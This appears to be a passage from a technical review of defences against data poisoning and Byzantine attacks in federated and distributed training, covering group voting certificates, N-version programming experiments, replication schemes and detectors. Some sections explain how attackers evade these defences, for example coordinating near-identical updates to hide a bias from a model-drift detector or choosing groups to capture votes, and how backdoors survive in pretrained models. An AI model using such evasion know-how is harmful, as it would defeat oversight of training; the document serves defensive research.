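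The random version could not certify any input against even one corrupted client on two small populations, with 20 groups for the 100 clients of CIFAR-10 and 15 for the 30 people in HAR. Even if all 20 models agree, the sampling estimate gives a lower bound of only 45% on the winner's share, so the server always abstains. Training 500 models on pairs of HAR users let it certify some inputs against eight corrupted clients, but each person then had to help train about 33 models instead of one.

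A backdoor did not lower certified accuracy much. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote protects against backdoors as long as the trigger does not already cause errors in models trained on clean data. The triggers Cao and colleagues tested were small and had little effect on clean models.

### Tests against single models

Cao and colleagues then ran actual attacks against group votes and single models, using the MNIST version with unequal data. They trained each single model with one of five rules for combining client updates: plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or FLTrust. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset (100 examples here) and weights each client's update by how well it agrees with that one. The group vote used the same five rules within 200 groups of about five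 clients, because Krum, the trimmed mean and the median do not work with two clients. The researchers tailored the untargeted attacks to the rule and tested a backdoor separately.

With few or no corrupted clients, the single models generally had equal or higher accuracy, and fewer backdoor attempts succeeded against them. The group vote did better than the single models when more clients were corrupted. FLTrust was an exception because it withstood the attacks with or without a vote. An operator with trusted data may therefore gain little from voting in practice, although a single FLTrust model has no certificate.

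Certified accuracy was about the same whether the groups used plain averaging or one of two robust rules, the trimmed mean and the median. Krum lowered it, because Krum uses only one client's update, which makes the models less accurate. FLTrust raised it when few clients were corrupted, because the clean dataset made the small groups' models more accurate.

### Weak models and differing data

More groups mean less data for each model. When Cao and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images among 1,000 clients and formed 500 groups, each model learned from about 120 images. Adding groups raised the number of corrupted clients the vote could withstand but made it less accurate when there was no attack.

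*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that any defence faces much the same trade-off. It conjectures that if a task needs a certain number of clean examples for accurate predictions, no method can tolerate more poisoned examples than roughly the size of the dataset divided by that number. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method available is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and improving the vote would mean finding models that learn from fewer examples. However, the conjecture concerns centrally held data and does not address groups of clients.

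Models trained on small groups of clients converge quickly. In FLCert's test, a group's model took fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model trained on all the clients. When Cao and colleagues limited each client to the same amount of work as it would do for the single model, certified accuracy with 100 corrupted clients was 73%, one point below their best result.

Differences between clients' data are a harder problem, because a group may lack some classes. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which each of 100 clients held only two of the ten digits, with 20 clients for each pair of digits. A random group of five covers all ten digits only about 4% of the time. Under FLCert's hashing, certified accuracy depended heavily on which clients were grouped together, with a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points at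 four corrupted clients. In Cao and colleagues' own test, with milder differences between clients and 500 groups, changing the hash made little difference.

CARVY-FL deliberately puts clients with different data in each group. Every client first trains for one pass over its data and sends the resulting update. The server clusters these updates to infer which clients hold similar data, then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. With 50 training images per client, CARVY-FL kept certified accuracy on MNIST above 80% with up to five corrupted clients, compared with two for FLCert, and above 60% with up to nine, compared with three. Accuracy without an attack was about 90% for both. Grouping similar clients together instead reduced accuracy without an attack to 26.7%, because no model learned to tell one pair of digits from another.

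On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL again tolerated about twice as many corrupted clients as FLCert. But at two of the four dataset sizes, clustering went wrong in one trial out of ten, and CARVY-FL's results at those sizes varied more than FLCert's.

CARVY-FL also loses an advantage of hashing, because a corrupted client can influence which cluster it joins by sending a misleading first update, as Nakada and colleagues acknowledge. It could probably also change where the server puts other clients, but the certificate assumes that every group without a corrupted client keeps the same members. The certified figures can therefore be relied on only if corrupted clients behave honestly until the groups are fixed.

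In a test against a real backdoor attack with eight corrupted clients, CARVY-FL cut the attack's success by about 50% on MNIST compared with FLCert. With ten or eleven corrupted clients, it sometimes did worse than FLCert. The experimenters had put each attacker in a separate CARVY-FL group, while hashing placed ten attackers in 8.7 groups on average.

### Scale, identities and outputs other than labels

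A server that uses a group vote has to store every group's model and run them all for each prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this practical for 500 models, since the server can compress them and run them in parallel. But a vote among disjoint groups can never certify a prediction against more corrupted clients than half the number of groups, however large the population is. With the 80,000 Reddit users split into 500 groups, the limit is 250 users, or 0.3%. The keyboard app with 100,000 corrupted phones among a billion would need at least 200,000 models.

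Random groups scale better, because their certificate depends on the share of clients that are corrupted rather than the number. If the server trains 500 models on random groups of 5,000 phones each, about 39% of all possible groups contain at least one of those 100,000 corrupted phones. To certify a label, the server must show that more than 89% of possible groups would vote for it, so it could certify only the inputs on which nearly all the models agree.

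FLCert-D also needs stable identities. An attacker who can register fake clients can easily exceed the certified number of malicious clients, and if clients could change their identifiers, they could choose their groups.

Both certificates apply to single labels. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that the usual certificate would count any change of token as a successful attack, even if the new wording was harmless. It proposes Targeted Partition Aggregation, which certifies that poisoning cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as a token, a phrase or something that emerges over several turns of conversation. The method extends Levine and Feizi's, which was designed for centrally held data, so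 its certificate is stated in terms of poisoned examples rather than corrupted clients.

Votes can also select actions. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each group of agents trains its own policy, a rule for choosing actions. When the possible actions form a fixed list, the system chooses one by majority vote among the policies. When an action is a quantity such as a steering angle, the system uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions.

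### Keeping a list of candidate models

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, also train several models, but their clients vote on the models themselves. The aim is to cope with a corrupted majority, which no aggregation rule can withstand using the updates alone. LiD-FL gets round this limit by returning a short list of models, at least one of which should be good, and letting each client choose using its own data. A round has five steps:

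1. The server picks one model at random from its list and sends it to one randomly chosen client.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update, or anything it likes if it is corrupted.
3. The server applies the update and adds the resulting model to the list as an extra candidate.
4. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest error on their own validation data.
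5. The server discards the model with the fewest votes.

The list must contain at least 1/γ models, rounded down, where γ is the honest share of clients. If 40% of clients are honest, the minimum is two, so the clients vote on three candidates. When all the honest clients support the same model, it gets at least 40% of the votes. The other two share at most 60%, so one gets at most 30%, and the server discards that one.

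Liu and colleagues proved that the best model on the list converges, up to a remaining error, if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a steep-sided bowl), the clients have identically distributed data, there are enough clients, and validation is reliable. If 40% of clients are honest and the list has two models, each client's estimate of a model's error must be accurate at least 94% of the time. Progress is slow because a round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens in one round out of five in this example.

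In the experiments, 60% of 35 clients were corrupted and carried out six untargeted attacks. With a convolutional network on FEMNIST, LiD-FL's best model reached at least 71% accuracy under every attack when corrupted clients voted for the worst model. Plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and norm-bounding each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. However, norm-bounding did better than LiD-FL when corrupted clients sent random noise, reaching 78% compared with 71%. LiD-FL's lowest result dropped to 60% when corrupted clients spread their votes at random over all but the best model.

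The honest clients in these tests had similar data and so tended to prefer the same model. If their data differed, their votes could split and the server might discard a good model. Liu and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Letting clients choose between group models

Mazetto and Zarpelão combine random groups, evaluation by clients and a final vote in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026). In each round, the server averages the models within each group and sends all the group models to every client. Each client tests them on its private validation data and continues training from the best one. After the last round, the group models vote on each prediction, as in FLCert.

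Mazetto and Zarpelão tested the method on MNIST with 30 or 50 clients and on HAR with 30, using three to five clients per group. They measured performance by the F1-score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. On MNIST with 50 clients, the score stayed above 0.8 with 90% of clients corrupted, whether those clients relabelled all their data as the digit 0 or sent models with every parameter set to zero. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median kept the score above 0.8 only with up to about 20% corrupted. Under two subtler attacks, which added noise or scaled down the gradients, the new method was only slightly better. Leaving out either the evaluation or the vote made the results worse.

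The 90% result probably arose because the corrupted clients in these tests sent bad updates but still chose honestly between the models. An honest majority of group models cannot explain it, because when 45 of 50 clients are corrupted, about 72% of random groups of three contain no honest client. When corrupted clients deliberately chose the worst model in a separate test, performance remained stable only until about half of the clients were corrupted.

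FLCert's certificate does not cover this method. A client can adopt a model from any group, so a poisoned model can spread to groups that contain no corrupted client. Choosing models by their performance on clean data also gives no protection, here or in LiD-FL, against a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Every client has to download and test up to 35 models in each round, which adds considerable communication and computation.

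### Detecting attacks when models drift apart

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) uses several models to detect an attack instead of outvoting it. The server trains a few copies of a small language model, such as DistilGPT-2, and draws a new random set of clients for each copy in every round. It regularly compares the copies' parameters and their errors on a set of test prompts. If one copy moves unusually far from the others, the server looks up which clients trained it and can exclude them, reduce their weight or restore an earlier version of the model.

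The reasoning is that random draws give the copies different numbers of corrupted clients, so an attack should push them apart. Suppose a share q of clients is corrupted and adds the same bias b to their updates. Let V_h and V_c be the variances of honest and corrupted updates, r the number of updates per copy, and η the step size. If two copies start the round with the same parameters, the expected squared distance between them after it is

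(2η²/r) · [q(1 − q)‖b‖² + q·V_c + (1 − q)·V_h].

Without an attack, the bracket is just V_h, so the attack increases the distance only if (1 − q)‖b‖² is greater than V_h − V_c. Behfar and Mortier note that corrupted clients can hide the effect of the bias by coordinating to send very similar updates, which makes V_c small. If 10% of clients are corrupted and all send the same update, they can add a bias slightly larger than the typical spread of honest updates without pushing the copies further apart. The bias still moves every copy in the same direction, so comparing the copies with one another cannot reveal it.

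Tests used 100 simulated clients and three copies over 20 rounds. The detection score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Against a backdoor, the method scored about 0.75 to 0.9 in one comparison, while trimmed-mean aggregation with an alarm for unusually large updates levelled off at 0.65 to 0.7. Flanders, a detector that tracks updates over time, fell to about 0.55. Such detectors have few updates from each client to compare when clients take part irregularly. At 20% participation, for example, a client appears only about four times in 20 rounds.

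Results varied with the type of attack. The score for scaled-up gradients peaked at around 0.8 and later fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. For attacks that drifted slowly over many rounds, it was 0.3 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The training data was a small set of sentence openings, with three backdoor trigger phrases. No attacker adapted to the detector. The method may therefore provide an early warning of crude attacks, but it gives no guarantee about any prediction.

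## Whether the versions fail separately

A vote helps most when the versions fail on different inputs. Two versions *fail independently* if one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Suppose three versions are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If they fail independently, exactly two are wrong on 2.7% of inputs and all three on 0.1%, so the majority is wrong on 2.8%. With five such versions, the majority is wrong on 0.9%. If the three versions always fail together, the majority is wrong on 10% of inputs, which is no better than a single version. If every failure hits exactly two of the three, the majority is wrong on 15% of inputs, which is worse than a single version.

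Separate development does not guarantee separate failure, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each separately developed version has a 55% chance of failing on the hardest tenth of the inputs and a 5% chance on the rest. Each version is then wrong 10% of the time overall, and a majority of three is wrong 6.4% of the time. Adding many more versions makes this worse, because the majority in a large enough group gets nearly every hard input wrong and the error rate rises towards 10%.

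*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's 1985 model of how often separately written versions fail on the same input. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The covariance between the two methods' values of θ then replaces the variance. It can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

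### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming rests on the "fundamental conjecture" that separate programming efforts will greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions (Avizienis, *Software Fault Tolerance*, 1990). Reliability calculations often made the stronger assumption that the versions' failures were statistically independent. Knight and Leveson reported the first large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

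Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

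The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

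Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323. If the programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Four programmers made the subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked the case of a 180-degree angle when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

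### The defenders reply

Algirdas Avižienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests too few and the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. Their own experiment at UCLA had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* in 1990.

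Their method does impose more discipline. Avizienis describes teams that must not communicate directly and must send every question in writing to a coordinating team. The specification can also require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms and tools.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA work. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, also rejected independence. On the statistical question, the critics had a plausible hypothesis about better methods but no measurements to support it.

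Voting still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, which is about 17 times lower. The individual rates imply that a vote among three independent programs would have failed only about once in a million inputs. The actual failure rate was more than 30 times as high. Knight and Leveson concluded that people should not rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, but they did not conclude that people should never use it.

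Later experiments also found real but limited gains. Bishop reports that an average group of three versions failed 4 times less often than a single version in the NASA study, and 13 times less often in a flight-control experiment that used the stricter method.

Bishop also explains why the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with "or", which masks an error in one condition unless all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on a share P₀ of inputs, and two versions contain independent internal errors with rates a and b. The errors become visible at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and both together at rate abP₀. That is 1/P₀ times what independence would predict, or ten times if P₀ is 0.1. But masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA task left little room for it and those programs still failed together, mainly because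 programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem.

Products from different suppliers can share very few faults. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a study of 181 bugs in four database servers, of which only four affected two servers and none affected more. But in a study of 13 operating systems, the two most diverse still had a 9.7% rate of common failure on system calls. Such figures vary too much between cases for a designer to assume one without measuring it.

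### Versions that learn

Machine-learning models can differ in architecture, training data or inputs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on the same pictures of German traffic signs. In their *weighted soft vote*, each network gives a probability for every possible sign, and the system adds these up, giving more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a 20 km/h limit as 70.

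The researchers then altered the test pictures slightly to cause errors. Under the stronger of two attack methods, at the lower of two strengths, the weighted soft vote was right 62.2% of the time, about 5 points more than the best single network, VGG16, at 56.8%. The paper instead compares the vote with AlexNet alone, which scored 46.9%, a gap of about 15 points. On a second set of signs, the weighted soft vote scored 93.1%, the best single network 92.1%, and a plain majority vote 91.0%. These attacks changed the pictures that trained networks had to classify, so the results do not show how a vote would cope with corrupted training.

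In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much detectors' errors overlap on images from a driving simulator, with no attacker. *Error coverage* is, roughly, the share of detections that at least one version gets right, so it is an upper limit on what any vote could achieve. The best group of three different architectures reached 0.947, compared with 0.869 for three detectors from the YOLO family. Varying the input helped less than varying the model. One detector fed by five cameras reached 0.903, while five different detectors on one camera reached 0.956.

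A majority vote may fall well short of a high limit, because it discards the right answer when only one version has it. Nagao and Machida also scored the combined detections by mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy. The best single detector scored 0.588, while the best of the 35 possible groups of three scored 0.571 under majority voting.

Large language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have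 allowed.

Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. That was 0.43 and 0.44 of the gain expected under independence. The choice of model mattered most:

| Programs in the vote | Share of expected gain, three versions | Share of expected gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
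| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The least correlated pair of models achieved 0.59 of the expected gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, at 0.97, was slightly worse than its stronger member alone, at 0.98. Programs were even more likely to fail together on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Different patterns of failure also often had the same cause in the code. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models. In the study, stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, but failures across repeated attempts by the same model remained highly correlated.

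### Counting contaminated versions

These results weaken any claim that a vote improves average accuracy by a predictable amount, but they do not affect the certificates for group votes. Those certificates already assume the strongest possible dependence, in which every contaminated model gives the attacker's chosen answer. They require only a limit on how many versions one participant can influence.

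The same distinction applies to votes among finished AI systems. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several models in parallel and acting only on an output that enough of them support. It adopts the classical rule that 3f + 1 models can tolerate f faulty ones, so four can tolerate one. This rule counts faulty models regardless of why they fail. If all four share a flaw, all four count as faulty and the guarantee does not apply. Strengthening the agreement protocol would not help, so deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. Whether those differences keep the number of faulty models at or below f is the same empirical question that Knight and Leveson asked about programs.

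In federated learning, the server can make contamination independent across groups by assigning clients at random. If 2% of a large population is corrupted and the server draws groups of five, each group has a 9.6% chance of containing a corrupted client. With three groups, the chance that at least two are contaminated is 2.6%, close to the figure in the opening example. This calculation relies on the random draw, so it holds only if attackers cannot choose their groups. Random assignment cannot make the honest models' mistakes independent, because those depend on the data and the task.

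### Shared clients, shared origins and shared blind spots

When groups overlap, a certificate remains valid but tolerates fewer corrupted clients. Suppose 400 of 500 models vote for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, and each client has trained at most 20 models. Eight corrupted clients can affect at most 160 models. If all of those switch from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 240 to 220. Nine clients can affect 180, enough to reverse the result. If each client had trained only one model, the same vote would withstand 169 corrupted clients. Overlap also gives the models more training data in common, so their errors are likely to coincide more often even when no client is corrupted.

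Giving every group the same pretrained model, as a server might do to save training time, is more dangerous. If that model contains a backdoor that survives the groups' training, all 500 versions may give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. The certificate compares training with and without corrupted clients, but the backdoor is present in both cases. It would therefore guarantee that about 250 corrupted clients could not change the label, even though the attacker chose it.

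If corrupted clients helped to train the starting model, they have influenced every group, and the number of corrupted clients that each prediction is certified to tolerate falls to zero. The server could start each group from random parameters instead, but small groups have little data and benefit most from pretraining. Starting the groups from several pretrained models with separate origins would restore a limit on how many versions one poisoned model can affect.

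Honest versions can also fail on the same inputs, and dividing the clients into groups can cause this. Suppose only ten of 1,000 clients hold examples of a rare class, and the server trains 500 models on separate pairs of clients. At most ten models are trained on any examples of that class. The others, at least 490, will outvote them, and the wrong answer may have a very high certified number. A single model trained on all 1,000 clients would at least have been trained on every example. The certificate remains valid, but the vote would not be more accurate than a single model for this class.

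### Varying the defence

An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can tailor updates to it. To counter this, the server can keep several rules and pick one at random each round, after the updates arrive. This beats the best single rule only if the updates that do the most damage under one rule do little under the others.

The five-client example from the start of this report shows how that can fail. The honest updates are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4), with an average of (2, 2). The table gives the squared error of three rules against two possible updates from the corrupted client, who knows the honest ones:

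| Corrupted update | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | Average over a random choice of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−100, −100) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.63 |
| (1.5, 0.2) | 3.49 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.81 |

The first update damages both the median and the trimmed mean as much as any single update can. The second is less extreme, so Krum selects it. A server that always used the trimmed mean would have an error of at most 0.89, but one that chose among the three rules at random could have an average error as high as 1.81. Choosing at random keeps the server from always using the worst rule, but it also means sometimes using a worse rule than necessary. Other updates or rules could change this balance, so an operator has to test the whole mixture against an attacker who optimises the attack for it.

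Repeated rounds also favour the attacker. If each round uses one of three rules at random, and a backdoor update can get past only one of them, a corrupted client that takes part in ten rounds has a 98% chance of getting through at least once, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Random switching is more useful against attacks that must succeed in many consecutive rounds.

Clients can also train models with different structures. A parameter vector designed for one network does not fit another, so an attacker who falsifies updates must prepare a separate update for each structure. But the server can no longer average all the clients' parameters. It must either combine the models' predictions or keep a separate pool of clients for each structure, which leaves each model with less data. Attackers must not be able to choose their pool. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and the server randomly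 divides all 100 into three pools, each pool of 33 will contain about seven attackers. If all 20 could join the same pool, they would make up 61% of it.

Different structures offer less protection against poisoned data, because a mislabelled picture or a backdoor trigger can mislead any network that trains on it, even if the attacker doesn't know which network that will be. The results for object detectors and LLM-written programs suggest that varied models share fewer errors than similar ones, but those experiments did not include corrupted training data.

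Some forms of diversity in computer security work even against an attacker who knows every version. Baudry and Monperrus describe *N-variant systems*, which run automatically generated variants of a program in parallel. One technique gives the variants separate ranges of memory addresses, so no address is valid in more than one of them. An attack that depends on a fixed address can then work in at most one variant, and the others behave differently, which reveals the attack.

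With robust aggregation rules, by contrast, an attack on one rule may also work on another, because they all let small deviations through. Fenaux and colleagues relied on this to attack 13 defences, but did not show that one update would defeat all 13 at once. A server could instead assign a different rule to each group in a group vote. The certificate would remain valid even if the attacker had prepared for every rule.

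## Repeating and checking the computation

In a datacentre, the server can take votes on single gradients as well as whole models by giving the same examples to several workers. Honest workers that start from the same parameters and examples should send the same vector, so if two results disagree, at least one is wrong. The server therefore doesn't need to judge whether an update looks unusual, as robust aggregation does, a judgement that goes wrong when honest participants differ.

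### Enough copies for an exact answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, prove a lower bound on the *replication factor* r, the number of workers that compute each gradient. If at most b workers are corrupted, r must be at least 2b + 1 for the server to recover the exact result whatever those workers do. With only 2b copies, b corrupted workers could all send the same false vector and tie the vote. The bound holds for any method of encoding the gradients.

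For b = 2, the replication factor is five. With 45 workers and a batch of 180 examples, each worker would process four examples without replication. DRACO's server forms nine groups of five workers and gives each group 20 examples. Every member computes the sum of the same 20 gradients, and the server keeps the vector that most members sent. Honest members outvote corrupted ones by three to two if both corrupted workers are in one group, and by four to one if they are in different groups. The server adds up the nine winning vectors and has exactly the sum that 45 honest workers would have produced.

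The trained model is therefore identical to one trained without an attack, and any proof that the ordinary algorithm converges still applies. The guarantee holds for any b corrupted workers, even if they know the defence and cooperate. A second version of DRACO arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each worker 2b + 1 adjacent gradients. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses a Fourier transform to locate the false vectors and recovers the sum from the others. This version does not need the number of workers to be a multiple of 2b + 1.

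The drawback is the extra computation. If 10% of workers are corrupted, a cluster of 20 needs five copies of every gradient, and a cluster of 200 needs 41. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which seven of 15 workers were corrupted, so all 15 had to process the whole batch, an arrangement that Blanchard and colleagues had rejected as pointless.

The main experiments compared DRACO with the geometric median, using 45 workers. In each round, one, three or five randomly chosen workers sent either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a vector with −100 in every position. When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 under the reversed-gradient attack, DRACO reached 90% accuracy with each number of attackers, and the geometric median never did. Both reached 88%, but DRACO did so 3.3 to 5.5 times faster.

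Measurements on a larger network, ResNet-152, show where the difference in speed comes from. With five corrupted workers sending constant vectors, one round took about 30 seconds under plain averaging, 68 under DRACO and 254 under the geometric median. DRACO's workers spent 21 seconds computing gradients, compared with less than two without replication, but the server needed only eight seconds to count their votes, compared with 212 to find the geometric median. DRACO is therefore faster only than rules that are slow to compute, and it is slower than a quick rule such as the coordinate-wise median.

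### A vote before the robust rule

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, gave up exact recovery in order to use fewer copies. DETOX uses votes to remove most of the false gradients and leaves the rest to robust aggregation:

1. Before training, the server divides the workers at random into groups of r, an odd number. The groups stay the same throughout.
2. In each round, all members of a group compute the gradient of the same examples.
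3. The server takes a majority vote in each group. If no vector has a majority, it uses zero.
4. It merges the winning vectors with a robust method. One option is to average them in small batches and take the median of the averages.

Attackers *capture* a group if they make up more than half of it. If 10% of workers are corrupted at random, attackers capture 2.8% of groups of three and 0.27% of groups of seven, on average. The same calculation applies to N-version redundancy: if three independent versions each fail on 10% of inputs, a majority of them fails on 2.8%. Using groups of three triples the computation and cuts the corrupted share that the robust rule has to handle from 10% to 2.8% on average.

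In Rajput and colleagues' experiments, five of 45 workers were corrupted and each group had three members. Counting the possible arrangements gives a 60% chance that the attackers capture no group. In the other 40% of cases, they capture one or two of the 15 groups and keep them for the whole run, because the groups never change.

In theory, the number of copies r needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of corrupted workers b. If r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ b, the number of captured groups is very likely to stay small however large the cluster is. For 16 corrupted workers that means 11 copies, compared with 33 for DRACO. But the proof requires that at most one worker in 80 is corrupted, so it does not cover the experiments, where one in nine was.

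The strongest attack in those experiments was "a little is enough" (ALIE). Corrupted workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients, then send a vector a limited number of standard deviations from the mean, so that it looks like an honest gradient. The table gives test accuracy for three robust rules, with and without DETOX. Bulyan is a stricter relative of Krum that selects several updates and then trims their values. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

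| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

These gains are large, but the vote may not account for all of them. Each DETOX worker processed 96 examples per round, while each worker in the comparison processed 32. The winning vectors were therefore averages over three times as many examples, which made the honest ones more alike and the ALIE attack harder to conceal. A fairer test would have given the robust rules the same amount of computation when used without DETOX. Every rule performed well against the cruder reversed-gradient attack, even without DETOX.

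### Attackers that choose their groups

The 2.8% figure assumes that corrupted workers are spread across groups at random. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker that knows the groups before choosing which workers to corrupt. Two workers are enough to capture a group of three, so an attacker with five of 45 workers can capture two of the 15 groups. The vote then makes matters worse, because the attacker controls 13% of the groups with only 11% of the workers. In a large cluster, an attacker with 10% of the workers can capture 15% of the groups.

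How realistic this is depends on when the attacker chooses which machines to corrupt. If it chooses them before the server draws the groups, the random draw protects the server even if the server publishes the result. An attacker that can break into more machines during training has time to study DETOX's permanent groups. Drawing new groups each round would remove most of that advantage, unless the attacker could also switch machines every round, as Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy allow.

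They also describe DRACO as a defence against randomly placed attackers, which is true of its experiments, but its guarantee holds even for the worst choice of b workers. Its weakness is that it guarantees nothing once there are more than b attackers.

ByzShield replaces the separate groups with overlapping assignments that spread any two workers' shared tasks as thinly as possible. In one design, the server splits the batch into 25 portions for 15 workers:

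1. It arranges the portions in a five-by-five grid.
2. It labels the cells with five symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Such a labelling is a *Latin square*.
3. Each symbol stands for one worker, which receives the five portions that carry its symbol.
4. The server repeats this with two more Latin squares and ten other workers, so that every portion goes to three workers.

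The three squares are *orthogonal*, meaning that any symbol from one square and any symbol from another coincide in exactly one cell. Any two workers therefore share at most one portion. For example, one worker receives portions 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21, another receives 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22, and they share only portion 0. If both are corrupted, they can outvote the third worker assigned that portion, but they have no majority on any other, so they control one of the 25 results (4%). With DETOX's five groups of three, two corrupted workers could control one result in five.

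Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested ByzShield by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each portion, always corrupting the most damaging set of workers. Under ALIE with three or five corrupted workers, ByzShield followed by the median was at least 20 percentage points more accurate on average than the median alone or DETOX. When nine corrupted workers sent reversed gradients, they captured 60% of DETOX's groups, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is no better than guessing. ByzShield trained a fairly accurate model with 36% of its portions captured, but Multi-Krum, which uses no replication, did better in that test.

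One full training run took 10.8 hours with ByzShield, compared with 4 hours with DETOX and 3.1 hours with the median alone. ByzShield was slower partly because each worker has to send a separate gradient for every portion it processes.

### Comparing workers across all their tasks

A vote on one portion ignores how the same workers behaved on the others. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022), which shares two authors with ByzShield, uses that information. Its scheme, Aspis, gives each possible set of three workers its own portion, so 15 workers need 455 portions.

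The server then links two workers if they agree on every portion they share. Honest workers always agree with one another, so they form a fully linked set. If one fully linked set is larger than all others, the server accepts its members as honest and ignores the other workers. Attackers that falsify all their results have no links to honest workers, and the server identifies all of them.

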